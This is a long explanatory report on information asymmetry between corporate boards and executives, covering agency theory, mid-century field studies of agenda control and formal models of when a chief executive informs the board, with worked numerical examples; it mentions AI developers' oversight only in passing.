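# Information asymmetry between corporate boards and management: what governance research has found and what it predicts for the oversight of AI risk

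## Why a board depends on the people it oversees

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, sets executives' pay, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss senior management. Shareholders elect its members. In large companies, most directors have their main career elsewhere or are retired, and they learn about the company chiefly from the executives they oversee. Management therefore knows things relevant to the board's decisions that the board does not, which economists call information asymmetry. Scholars have studied it in ordinary companies since the 1930s. It also exists at AI developers, where staff who answer to the executives run the tests of how dangerous a new system might be.

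### Directors, committees and board papers

An inside director is a board member who is also an executive or employee of the company. An outside director (in Britain, a non-executive director) is a board member whom the company does not employ. To count as independent, an outside director must also have no material business or family tie to the company or its executives. The chief executive's cousin, or a partner in a law firm that depends on the company's fees, can therefore be an outside director but not an independent one. In their 2016 review, *The Role of Financial Reporting and Transparency in Corporate Governance*, Armstrong, Guay and colleagues note that researchers usually classify such people separately, as affiliated or "gray" directors.

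Outsiders now fill most board seats. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that analyses the filings of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, counted 10.7 directors on the average board, 9.2 of them independent. On 65% of these boards, the chief executive was the only director who was not independent. The chief executive is also less likely than before to be the chair, who leads the board and runs its meetings. One person held both posts at 73% of the companies in 2004 and at 39% in 2025. Only 42% had an independent chair in 2025, so at roughly a fifth of the companies the chair was someone else with ties to the company, such as a former chief executive.

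Committees do much of the board's detailed work. Most American boards have three or four committees (Jones, 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*), with about four directors on each of the main ones (Sikora, 2025, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*). The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, the compensation committee handles executives' pay, and the nominating committee looks for new directors. At S&P 500 companies, the full board met 7.1 times a year on average and the audit committee 8.1 times.

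Outside directors spend a few hundred hours a year on all this. Sikora, of the American directors' association NACD, reported that this rose from under 250 hours to over 300 within a decade. In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), directors of American public companies gave a lower figure, 242 hours, including travel. An executive who works 45 hours a week for 48 weeks works 2,160 hours a year. An outside director therefore gives the company between a ninth and a seventh of one executive's time, and the company has many executives. Adding hours would help only up to a point because, as Sikora observes, directors who spend much more time at a company invite doubts about their independence.

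Directors spend a good part of those hours reading board papers, the documents that management sends them before a meeting. Gearing-Bell's *Board reporting* summarises research on 1,676 organisations, in which the average set ran to 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025) estimates that directors read at most 30 pages an hour and spend three to four hours on each set. The two samples differ, and Board Intelligence sells board-reporting services, so it has an interest in finding the papers too long. Still, the figures suggest that a typical director reads about half of each set. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in one survey had heard from directors within two years that the material was too long. Guidance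 from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland concludes that more data has not made boards better informed. Directors who are short of time read the summary, which management writes.

### The agency problem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, as "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", will not watch over it as partners watch over theirs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with this passage and gave the idea the form that economists still use. In an agency relationship, one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and hands over some authority to make decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The agency problem is the conflict that arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does.

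Jensen and Meckling divided its cost into three parts:

agency costs = monitoring expenditure + bonding expenditure + residual loss

Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection. Bonding expenditure is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example by hiring an auditor to vouch for the accounts. Residual loss is the money the principal still loses from decisions that go against its interests after both have spent what is worth spending. It does not fall to zero, because at some point another dollar of monitoring prevents less than a dollar of loss.

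Their main example was the perquisite, such as an office grander than the work requires. Suppose a perquisite costs the company one dollar and gives the manager enjoyment worth b dollars. A sole owner buys it only if b is greater than 1. A manager who owns 5% of the company bears five cents of the cost, so he or she gains whenever b is above 0.05. Any perquisite with b between 0.05 and 1 is wasteful, and the other shareholders bear most of the cost. A larger stake narrows that range. Ma and Shleifer (2025) point out in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that diverting money is different because each diverted dollar is worth a full dollar to the manager. A modest shareholding therefore deters hardly any diversion, which they say is why earlier writers looked to the law instead.

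Ma and Shleifer find two further complaints in the older literature, that managers slack off and that they pursue growth for its own sake. Executives who want a larger company want the power and standing that come with it. Later models call such rewards private benefits of control, which are what a chief executive gains personally from making the decisions, apart from the company's profit. Armstrong and colleagues note that managers cannot always be relied on to report truthfully what harms them, so a board may not hear the truth about poor results or private benefits. They add that boards have wide powers to discipline managers and could probably contain most of the conflict if they had the same information as managers.

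### Who proposes and who approves

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) clarified the board's role by dividing a business decision into four steps. For a new factory, executives work out the proposal (initiation), the board approves it (ratification), executives build and run the plant (implementation), and the board measures and rewards their performance (monitoring). Fama and Jensen called initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. They found this separation in large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, nearly always with some kind of board at the top.

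Fama and Jensen saw a weakness in this arrangement. Good control requires what they called specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another, and managers hold it. So they expected an effective board to include several top managers. Each could inform the board about the others' proposals and performance, and would be safe from reprisals because in practice nobody could dismiss them without the board's consent. Outside directors would arbitrate between the managers and handle matters such as executive pay, and would do both honestly to protect their reputations as experts in control.

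Boards have since reduced their number of insiders, and on most large American boards the chief executive is now the only one. Other executives who attend do so as presenters, without a vote or a director's protection. The change made boards more independent but lost them some inside knowledge. The right to ratify proposals also gives a board no control over those that management never makes, and field studies in the twentieth century found that executives largely controlled the agenda.

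Directors both monitor and advise management. Monitoring means checking management and, if necessary, overruling or replacing it, while advising means counseling management on decisions that management keeps. Many directors seem to prefer shaping strategy to monitoring. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) reports a survey from the early 1990s, with few Americans in it, in which 75% of directors said that they set strategy and overall direction and 45% said that they oversaw top management. Both jobs require knowledge of the company, and monitoring also requires independence. The two jobs can conflict, because executives who fear interference have reason to tell directors less, a problem that economists later derived formally.

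### Four ways of not knowing

Researchers usually rank management as the best informed about a company, outside directors next and shareholders last, though an outside director may well know more than the chief executive about capital markets or the law. Outside directors know less about the company because of information cost, which is the time, effort and skill they need to learn what insiders know. Armstrong and colleagues report that researchers expect this cost to be highest in fast-growing companies with heavy research spending and few physical assets. Auditors, regulators, analysts and journalists supply some facts, but directors get most of their information from the executives. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that findings from studies of many industries may not hold in a particular industry.

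A board that "did not know" may have been in any of four situations.

A board may miss a risk because it never reaches the agenda. For example, a dairy company might run its main plant for two years without a spare refrigeration unit while the directors spend their meetings on an acquisition and nobody raises maintenance.

Executives may withhold facts from the board. For example, when directors ask about next year's sales, a finance chief who knows that the largest customer has given notice may not mention it.

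Managers may soften or leave out bad news before it reaches the board, without anyone lying. For example, site managers might record a dozen near-accidents, the regional office might report "some incidents", and the board papers might describe safety as in line with target. If each of four layers of management passes on half of the bad news it receives, one sixteenth reaches the board.

Directors may also have all the information they need and be unable to interpret it. ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, notes that insurers' board papers often include an entire regulatory report of a hundred pages or more on the firm's solvency. A director who made a career in retail can read every page and still miss that one assumption about future claims is far too optimistic.

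The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems does little for another. An engineer on the dairy's board would understand refrigeration but would still have to think to ask about it. A confidential line for employees might have exposed the lost customer but would not have helped the retailer with the solvency report. Directors' good intentions are not enough either. *Are boards designed to fail?*, by Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus, treats a board as a group that must obtain, process and share information, and examines what obstructs each task. IEDP's summary of their work, *Barriers to Corporate Governance*, lists ten structural barriers, including board size and the firm's complexity, and attributes most failures to these rather than to lazy or incompetent directors.

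### Measuring what boards do

Outsiders can rarely watch a board at work, so most statistical studies compare published data, such as the proportion of independent directors, with a measure of company results. One common measure is return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. Another is Tobin's Q, the company's market value divided by what its assets would cost to replace. A figure above 1 means that investors value the company at more than that replacement cost. Studies of what directors know often use the abnormal return, the return on a share trade beyond what the market earned over the same period. If a director buys shares that gain 9% in six months while the market gains 5%, the abnormal return is four percentage points. One such trade may be luck, but directors who beat the market over thousands of trades probably knew something that other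 investors didn't.

A correlation between the make-up of boards and company results is weak evidence that boards affect results, because companies choose their boards to suit their circumstances. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with an example of two firms. With numbers invented here for illustration, a sprawling conglomerate does best with fourteen directors and earns 6% on its assets, while a simple retail chain does best with eight and earns 10%. Comparing the two would suggest that large boards do harm, yet the conglomerate would earn less than 6% if it cut its board to eight. Company results can also affect the make-up of the board, for instance when a company in trouble brings in outside directors to reassure its investors.

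One way around this difficulty is to use a natural experiment, a change imposed from outside, such as a new law, that lets researchers separate cause from correlation. If a law requires a majority of independent directors, some companies must change their boards while others already comply, and researchers can compare how the two groups fare before and after the law. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

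## 1932 to 1993: field studies find executives in control of the agenda

A board that approves and monitors decisions must be able to refuse what executives propose. Half a century before Fama and Jensen described that role, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that management in effect chose the directors at many of the largest American companies, which gave reason to doubt that boards could refuse.

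### How directors got their seats

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, described how management controlled the election of directors. A small shareholder could stay away from the election, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign a proxy giving the vote to a committee. Management appointed the committee and the committee elected the directors, so management could "virtually dictate their own successors". Often no shareholder owned enough shares to interfere. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder owned 0.34% of the shares at the end of 1929, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%.

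Means classified 44% of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies as controlled by management, and these held 58% of the combined wealth of all 200. The percentages are rough because he had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspaper reports and "street knowledge" for many of the rest. He also described how John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, forced out its chairman, Colonel Stewart, in 1929. Stewart had refused Rockefeller's request to resign, and the whole board had backed him, so Rockefeller had to wage an expensive public campaign for the other shareholders' votes.

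Berle and Means concluded in their 1932 book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, that control was generally passing to a management "capable of perpetuating its own position" (in the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*). By "management" they meant the board and the senior officers together, as the law did. Their evidence therefore concerns how directors got their seats. Researchers had to interview directors to learn whether they would challenge the officers in a meeting.

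### What directors told Mace and Lorsch

Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed directors and executives during the 1960s and published the results in 1971 as *Directors: Myth and Reality*. *Embattled CEOs* (Kahan and Rock, 2008) reproduces some of the answers. One executive told Mace that a board was about as useful as the president (then the usual title of a chief executive) wanted it to be. Another said that new directors soon learned to go along with the president's recommendations, because those who did not tended to lose their seats. A third described a board with some very able outsiders who "just don't do a damn thing as directors" and would never cross "the old man". Mace remarked that he heard this view many times.

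Mace concluded that presidents of companies with scattered shareholders held the real control and decided what directors did and did not do. Most used this power with moderation. They seldom had to spell the arrangement out, because many of their directors were presidents of other companies and ran their own boards the same way. Mace found that the typical board did not help set the company's objectives, strategies or policies.

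Jay Lorsch, also of Harvard, and Elizabeth MacIver used questionnaires and interviews to study a large sample of public company directors. *Pawns or Potentates*, their 1989 book, concluded that directors were closer to being the chief executive's pawns than the rulers the law intended. Lorsch (2013) later explained why in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms*. The typical board met six times a year for about a day. Most directors had other full-time jobs and little experience of the company's business. Executives knew more about every issue and also controlled the information directors received, though Lorsch does not suggest that they deliberately withheld it.

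The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive or cut his pay, but they could hardly threaten to do so at every disagreement. In practice their power depended on acting together, and two conventions made that difficult. Directors thought it improper to criticise the chief executive in a board meeting or to discuss the company among themselves in his absence. A director with doubts therefore had no acceptable place to voice them. Boards also seldom discussed the company's purpose. Some directors believed that it existed to enrich shareholders, others that it also served employees, customers and communities, and they voted on the same proposals with these different aims in mind.

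Lorsch and the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton reported that independent directors worried more about the amount and complexity of the information they received than about a lack of it (Lipton and Lorsch, 1992, *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*).

### How agenda control works

Agenda control is the power to decide which matters reach the board, when, and with which options. Kahan and Rock distinguish it from the power to determine the outcome of a vote and from the power to act without one. They argue that a chief executive who can keep a matter from the board and then act on it alone is as powerful as one who can dictate the board's votes.

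In a 1992 survey that Lipton and Lorsch cite, the chief executive was also the chair at 80% of companies, so the person whose work the board was reviewing also drafted its agenda. Directors may not notice that a subject is missing from the agenda, and sometimes they notice but don't raise it. In a survey reported in PricewaterhouseCoopers' *CEOs Still Reluctant to Hand Over Reins to Boards* (2005), 47% of boards were dissatisfied with their planning for the next chief executive. Of those, 66% did not have the subject on their regular agenda, and 26%, or about one in eight of all boards surveyed, had chosen not to address it because the current chief executive was uncomfortable with it.

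The timetable also limits what directors can discuss. Lipton and Lorsch observed that management's reports and formalities took up too much of the meeting in many boardrooms. If twelve directors meet for six hours and presentations fill four of them, each director has ten minutes to speak about the whole agenda. If the chair puts a contentious plant closure last, after a long review of the quarter's sales, the directors may reach it with only twenty minutes left before they leave for their flights. The chair can also decide whom to call on and when to move to the next item.

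The options included in a proposal matter as much as its place in the meeting. For example, a chief executive might want to buy a competitor. Buying the whole firm would add $10 million to the company's value, buying only its best factory would add $40 million, and doing nothing would add nothing. The chief executive prefers the whole firm because running a bigger company brings private benefits of control. A board that saw all three options would choose the factory. But if the board papers included only the full purchase and doing nothing, even a careful board that cared only about shareholders would approve the purchase, because it adds $10 million. Shareholders would then be $30 million worse off than if the company had bought the factory, even though every figure in the papers was correct.

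A director could ask for other options, but only if he or she suspects that a better one exists, and the executives who left it out would be the ones to develop that option. Kelli Alces, a legal scholar, points out that when a board votes on a matter, the officers brief it, along with experts the officers selected.

Asking also carries a social risk. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) describe an effective monitor as someone who requests more information when it is needed, raises problems, and raises them again if the answer is unsatisfactory, knowing that this may bring social strain and extra work. In the boardrooms that Lorsch and MacIver studied, such a director broke the convention against criticising the chief executive, who often had the most influence over who filled board seats. The convention against private discussion made speaking up even harder. If seven of twelve directors doubt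 a proposal but have not spoken to one another, each may assume that he or she is alone and vote in favour, and the minutes will then record a unanimous vote.

### Jensen's diagnosis

Michael Jensen, whose work with Meckling and Fama had shaped the economic theory of boards, took up these findings in his 1993 presidential address to the American Finance Association out of concern about waste. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, Jensen (1993) compared the results of a decade's spending on research and equipment at 432 companies with a benchmark that assumed a 10% return. General Motors finished last, $90 billion to $115 billion behind the benchmark, depending on the assumptions. The average company roughly matched or beat it, so the waste was concentrated in a minority of firms, some very large and famous. Jensen thought effective boards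 would have stopped the worst cases early. Research he cited found that the annual rate at which chief executives lost their jobs rose only from 3% to 6% after two years of poor results.

He blamed "bad systems or rules, not bad people". The chief executive almost always determined the agenda and the information given to the board, which severely limited what even highly talented directors could contribute. Boards also valued politeness over frankness. Chief executives gained control of their boards by rewarding agreement and discouraging conflict, and small problems that an attentive board might have corrected grew into crises.

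Jensen's example was John Hanley, the retired chief executive of the chemical company Monsanto. Another chief executive invited Hanley to join his board, and Hanley accepted on condition that he could first meet the company's general counsel and outside accountants, who could tell him things the chief executive might not. At the first board dinner, the chief executive told the table that Hanley seemed confused about whether they wanted him as a director or as chief executive. The other directors learned that such a request would bring a public rebuke. Hanley later decided he should have known from that dinner that the man would ignore his advice. He resigned within about a year.

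The story is Hanley's own account, which Jensen took from a 1992 article, and the other chief executive is not named. Nothing in it suggests that the company had anything to hide. The losses at General Motors don't show that its directors lacked information either, since they may have known about the bad investments and done nothing. According to Jensen, directors also failed to act because they owned few shares, their boards were too large for frank discussion, and fear of lawsuits encouraged them to avoid losses more than to create value.

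### How good is this evidence?

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what directors and executives said about themselves and one another, and people can overstate or understate their own board's role. Henke (1986), in *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, studied more than 225 American firms. Most of the chairmen told him that their boards took no part in strategic planning, but he found that in practice the boards did. Mace's finding that boards stayed out of strategy may therefore partly reflect how executives liked to talk. The Business Roundtable, which lobbies for chief executives, objected to *Pawns or Potentates*, arguing that chief executives accepted the board's right to rule. That objection is weak, because a chief executive can sincerely accept the board's authority and still write its agenda. Researchers later obtained board minutes and could count what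 directors did.

The studies agree, but they were not fully independent. Mace and Lorsch worked at the same school, Lorsch was an author of both the 1989 book and the 1992 proposal, and Jensen praised that proposal in his address. The best reason to believe the studies is that many of the people interviewed had little to gain from their answers, since admitting to being passive does not make a director look good.

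The findings also come mostly from large American companies whose chief executive chaired the board, an arrangement that has since become much less common. Kahan and Rock argue that American chief executives have lost power since about 2000, including some of their control over the agenda, though they concede that such power is hard to observe and that their analysis is partly speculative. *Directors Really Spreading Their Wings* (PLANSPONSOR, 2005) reports a survey that supports their view. In it, 92% of directors said that they had influence over the meeting agenda, and 95% said that board members voiced opinions that conflicted with the chief executive's. These answers are self-reported, like the older ones, and more flattering to directors. "Influence" may mean only adding an item to a list that someone else has written. The older findings about agendas and manners probably apply less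 to a board with an independent chair, who can set the agenda but still depends on executives to learn what could go on it.

### The case for independent directors

In *Directors Who Do Not Direct* (1934), William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, listed the remedies then in circulation. One was a return to smaller, simpler companies whose boards would consist mainly of managers and others who knew the business intimately. By the early 1990s, most reformers instead wanted more outsiders on boards. Lipton and Lorsch proposed boards of at most ten, with at least two independent directors for every director who had ties to the company. One of the independent directors would act as a lead director, whom the chief executive would consult about agendas and whether directors were getting adequate information.

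Jensen went further in 1993 and proposed that the chief executive be the only insider on the board. In 1983 he and Fama had wanted several top managers on the board to inform it about one another, but he now thought it almost impossible for anyone who reported to the chief executive to criticise that person openly. Under his proposal, other executives could attend as guests, directors would meet them regularly, and an independent chair would help set the agenda. Britain's Cadbury Report of 1992 also recommended independent directors and a chair who was not the chief executive.

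Over the 1990s many American boards voluntarily adopted much of this programme, including meetings without the chief executive, where directors could compare their doubts. These meetings addressed a problem that Lorsch and MacIver had documented. The case for simply adding independent directors was weaker, because most directors of these boards already came from outside, and Mace's informant had complained of able outsiders who did nothing. In *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, Solomon (1978) had examined Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which added outside directors and committees under court order, and concluded that the problem was too complex for so simple a solution. An independent director may be freer to ask awkward questions but, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* points out, often depends on management for information about its own performance.

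*How Boardroom History Is Writing Its Future* (Lorsch, 2014) notes that Enron, Tyco and WorldCom all had majority-independent boards when their accounting scandals broke. American lawmakers and stock exchanges responded in 2002 and 2003 by requiring boards to have independent directors.

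## 1998 to 2021: models of what a chief executive tells the board

Around the time of the 2002 and 2003 rules, economists were working on models in which directors without ties to management could end up knowing less. The rules were based on the assumption that such directors would oversee management better. The field studies had found that executives controlled what boards heard, but they offered no way to predict when an executive would be frank or silent. In a formal model, economists specify what each person wants and knows, then work out what each would do if all acted in their own interest and expected the others to do the same.

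Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modelled how a chief executive comes to have a lenient board. The directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability after seeing a period of results. If the results are poor, they may look for a replacement. If the results are good, a replacement would probably be worse, so the chief executive can bargain over pay and over who fills vacant board seats. Adams and colleagues explain that the directors give way mostly on the seats because they believe they already monitor about the right amount. A slightly less strict board would then do little harm, whereas each extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. A successful chief executive therefore ends up with directors who are less inclined to reassess his or her ability.

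*CEO-Board Dynamics* found this pattern in data from 1920 to 2011. Boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer he or she stayed, especially after good results, though the effect of tenure was small. Hermalin and Weisbach considered what directors find out for themselves but did not address what an executive would choose to tell them.

### When silence pays

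In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) asked when a chief executive would volunteer information to the board. They assumed that the chief executive dislikes losing control of decisions and that the board depends on the chief executive for facts about the company. They also assumed that the board's advice makes the company more valuable without restricting what the chief executive may do, and that a better-informed board gives better advice and intervenes more effectively. Informing the board therefore brings the chief executive better advice but also a greater risk of being overruled.

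Suppose the decision is how large a factory to build. The right size, a, lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the size the company actually builds is y. Events run in this order:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is (I).
2. The chief executive learns the facts about the project and either gives them to the board or keeps them. He or she can withhold facts but not falsify them.
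3. The board decides how hard to monitor. Its choice sets the probability, m, that it takes the decision out of the chief executive's hands.
4. If the board takes control, it chooses the size. Otherwise an informed board gives advice and the chief executive chooses.

A board that has the facts can combine them with its own knowledge and work out a. A board without them knows only that the average is one half. The three parties have these payoffs, leaving out fixed amounts such as salaries:

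Shareholders: −(y − a)²

Board: −(y − a)² − m²/(2I)

Chief executive: −(y − a − g)², plus b if he or she keeps control

Shareholders' loss grows with the square of the difference between the factory's size and the right size, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss. The board shares the shareholders' aim but dislikes monitoring. A more independent board dislikes it less, since confronting a stranger is easier than confronting a friend. The chief executive wants a factory larger than the right size by an amount g, the executive's bias, and also enjoys a private benefit of control, b.

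Even a well-informed board cannot give the chief executive perfect advice. If the board named the exact size and the chief executive believed it, the chief executive would add g. The board would then have reason to name a smaller figure, and the chief executive would expect that and add more. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like these, which cannot be verified and carry no penalty for being false. The board can still convey some information by using broad terms, such as "small", "medium" or "large". The variance that remains after such advice is s. Without advice it is 1/12, the variance of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

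The board monitors harder when taking control would gain more for shareholders:

| | Shareholders' loss if the chief executive decides | Loss if the board decides | Gain from taking control | Monitoring chosen (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed board | s + g² | 0 | s + g² | I(s + g²) |
| Uninformed board | 1/12 + g² | 1/12 | g² | Ig² |

An uninformed board that takes control can remove the chief executive's bias but still has to guess the size, so it has little reason to intervene. Sharing the facts raises the probability of intervention by Is. The chief executive compares this risk with the benefit of advice, which cuts his or her expected error from 1/12 to s. After some terms cancel, he or she shares the facts if

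1/12 − s ≥ Is(b − s)

The left side is the value of the advice and the right side is the expected cost of the extra monitoring. Solving for I gives the most independent board that the chief executive would still inform:

I' = (1/12 − s) / (s(b − s))

Making the board more independent helps shareholders up to this threshold, because the board corrects the chief executive more often. Just above the threshold, the chief executive stops sharing information with the board, which then loses its ability to advise and most of its reason to intervene.

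### A worked example

Let the bias g be 0.05 and the private benefit b be 8. With this bias, the board's advice can distinguish at most three intervals, which run from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 1. The lowest interval is the widest because the board wants a smaller factory than the chief executive does, so its advice to build small is less credible. The variance left after advice, s, is about 0.0159, less than a fifth of the variance without advice, 1/12.

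The threshold I' is then about 0.53, on a scale where 1 is a fully independent board. The chief executive will inform a board up to that level of independence. With a fully independent board (I = 1), advice would raise the chief executive's payoff by about 0.067, but the extra risk of losing control would lower it by about 0.127, so he or she says nothing.

Now suppose that in half of all cases only the chief executive has the facts, and in the other half the board learns them anyway, for instance from published data. A board with I = 0.53 is informed in every case, and shareholders' expected loss is about 0.018. With a board at I = 1, the loss is the same to three decimal places when the facts are public, but it rises to about 0.086 when they are private, because the chief executive keeps silent. The average is 0.052, nearly three times the loss with the friendlier board.

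The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Only the comparison matters, and it depends on the values chosen. The more independent board, when informed, takes control in about 2% of cases and the friendlier one in about 1%, so the shareholders give up almost nothing by appointing the friendlier board. If intervention were more common, they would give up more by doing so. If b were 4 instead of 8, the threshold would exceed 1 and the chief executive would inform even a fully independent board. The model therefore favors friendly directors only when executives value control highly, directors have useful advice to give, and the facts are hard to obtain elsewhere.

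The case for a friendly board is clearest when only the chief executive has the facts. In the example, a fully independent board would then learn nothing, and the loss would always be 0.086. A board with no power (I = 0) would hear everything and give advice, and the loss would be 0.018. If the board always learns the facts from someone else, the chief executive's silence does no harm and full independence is best. Measures that give directors another source of information therefore make independence more useful.

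But when the chief executive's bias is very large (g of at least a quarter), no advice from the board is credible, s equals 1/12 and the threshold falls to zero. The chief executive then gains nothing by talking, however friendly the directors are.

### Why the board does not punish silence

In the model, a board cannot force the chief executive to talk by threatening closer monitoring if he or she stays silent. The board decides how hard to monitor after it has seen whether the chief executive shares the facts. After silence, taking control is worth only g² to the board, and the directors would lose more from heavy monitoring than they would gain. The chief executive knows this in advance, so the threat is not credible.

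The threat would work if the directors could commit themselves to carrying it out. Adams and colleagues point out that nearly all models of this kind depend on some such limit on what a board can do. If a board could commit itself fully to how it would use information, and could also pay the chief executive enough to reveal it, shareholders would not need to worry about who sat on the board. The problem arises if either is impossible. A friendly board partly substitutes for commitment, because the chief executive can trust it not to make full use of what it learns. Economists have seldom explored why boards cannot commit themselves, but the assumption seems plausible because boards have trouble binding their successors. A board with a settled practice of dismissing executives who conceal information might avoid the problem.

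The model also treats the directors as one person. In a 1998 model by Warther, by contrast, each director forms a private opinion of the chief executive, and a director who criticizes the chief executive risks losing their seat if the others disagree. So even directors who together have enough information may fail to use it, as Lorsch and MacIver found when directors kept their doubts to themselves.

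Separating advice from monitoring removes the conflict that keeps the chief executive silent, because the chief executive can tell everything to advisers who cannot take control. Many European countries have two-tier boards, with one body to oversee management and another to run the company. But the overseers may then know less than they would on a single board. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, gives this as a reason not to leave advice to management consultants, because directors who advise also hear things that help them monitor.

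In laboratory experiments published in 2008 and reviewed by Adams and colleagues, Gillette and co-authors had people play directors on several kinds of board. Two-tier boards tended to be too cautious, and boards controlled by outsiders usually achieved the best results. The participants played for small sums and had no careers to protect, so the experiments probably understate how much an executive would give up to stay in control.

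### Who should control the board

In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose between friendly and unfriendly outside directors. Fama and Jensen had proposed putting more insiders on the board and having them inform the outsiders. *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005) explains why insiders might do so. In this model, the outside directors know little about the company's projects but help choose the next chief executive. An inside director who wants the job can improve his or her chances by telling them which projects are bad.

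Suppose a chief executive proposes an acquisition that two division heads on the board know to be too expensive. If one of them warns the outside directors, the outsiders can join with the insiders to stop it and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. Adding insiders increases competition to succeed the chief executive, which gives them more reason to warn the outsiders, but it also gives them more votes for projects that they themselves like. Adding outsiders offsets those votes but makes the board larger and harder to coordinate.

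Adams and colleagues call the model clever but doubt that executives behave this way. In the field studies, managers almost never turned against their chief executive, and people who report wrongdoing usually suffer for it. Even Sherron Watkins took her concerns about Enron's accounts to its chief executive, not to the outside directors. The model also hardly applies to boards where the chief executive is the only insider.

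Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, made a more general case that insiders should sometimes control the board. In their model, the right decision depends on two pieces of information. Insiders learn one, such as what a new factory would cost to run, through their work. Outsiders can learn the other, such as how the market will develop, but only by making the effort to apply their general expertise to the company. The insiders want a larger project than is best for shareholders. Whichever group controls the board can decide or leave the decision to the other, and because the groups' aims differ, neither tells the other everything it knows.

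A simplified version without communication shows the trade-off. Suppose the uncertainty about the insiders' information, measured by its variance, is 9, and the uncertainty about the outsiders' is 2. The insiders also want a project 2 units too large, which costs shareholders 2², or 4. If the outsiders decide, they must guess what the insiders know, and the expected loss is 9. If the insiders decide, they must guess what the outsiders know and will also make the project too large, so the expected loss is 2 + 4 = 6, and shareholders should prefer that the insiders decide. If the variance of the insiders' information were only 5, the expected loss with the outsiders deciding would fall to 5, and shareholders should prefer the outsiders.

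With partial communication the losses are smaller, but the same quantities matter. Insider control is better than outsider control only if the inside information is sufficiently more important than the outside information and also large relative to the insiders' bias. Harris and Raviv add that outsiders may have more reason to learn about the company when they do not control its board, because insiders will not leave a decision to outsiders who have not studied it, whereas outsiders who control the board can decide without studying it.

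Outsiders also have less reason to study the company when there are many of them. One director who reads the engineering report can tell the rest what is in it, so each can hope that somebody else will read it. Adding outsiders gives the board more people to draw on but leaves each of them knowing less, so the model gives a best number of outside directors, which depends on the company.

Uninformed outsiders can still be useful. In experiments that Gillette and co-authors published in 2003, the insiders knew which projects were good but profited from every project, while the outsiders did not know but could veto any project. The average project lost money. The outsiders could in theory have rejected everything, but in the great majority of cases the players accepted only the good projects. Harris and Raviv observe that this result depends on the average project being bad. If most projects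 are good, an uninformed board has no reason to use its veto, so they suspect that the players would have approved everything.

### Boards that disagree with the chief executive

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly director is reluctant to take control. Directors can also be friendly in the sense that they share some of the chief executive's goals, or they can have opposing goals. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016) compared such boards in *Biased Boards*. They call a board antagonistic if it prefers smaller investments than shareholders do, which might be true of a board of bankers who represent lenders or of accountants worried about their reputations. In their model, the board can try to discover the facts itself or ask the chief executive.

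A numerical example, constructed for this report from their assumptions, shows what a friendly board can gain. Demand for a product is equally likely to be low or high. The best investment is nothing if demand is low and $100 million if it is high. The chief executive has a private forecast that is right 95% of the time and wants to invest $50 million more than is best for shareholders. The board decides how much to invest, and for now it cannot investigate demand itself.

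Suppose the forecast is bad. Allowing for its 5% chance of error, shareholders would want to invest $5 million, and the chief executive wants to invest $55 million. If the chief executive reports the forecast honestly to a board that wants what shareholders want, the board invests $5 million, which is $50 million less than the chief executive wants. If the chief executive lies, the board invests $95 million, which is only $40 million more. So the chief executive lies, and the board, knowing this, learns nothing from the report.

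If the directors are instead slightly friendlier and want to invest $5 million more than shareholders do, an honest report leads to an investment of $10 million and a lie leads to one of $100 million. Both amounts are $45 million from what the chief executive wants, so the chief executive gains nothing by lying. In the model's terms, the information is worth about eighty times what the overinvestment costs.

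If the forecast were right only 60% of the time, the same chief executive would tell the truth only to directors who wanted to overinvest by $40 million. That overinvestment would cost about sixteen times what the forecast is worth. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that a friendly board is better when the chief executive's information is good, but that shareholders can do better with an antagonistic board when it is poor. Antagonistic directors expect to disagree with the chief executive and learn little from the conversation, so they work harder to find the facts themselves.

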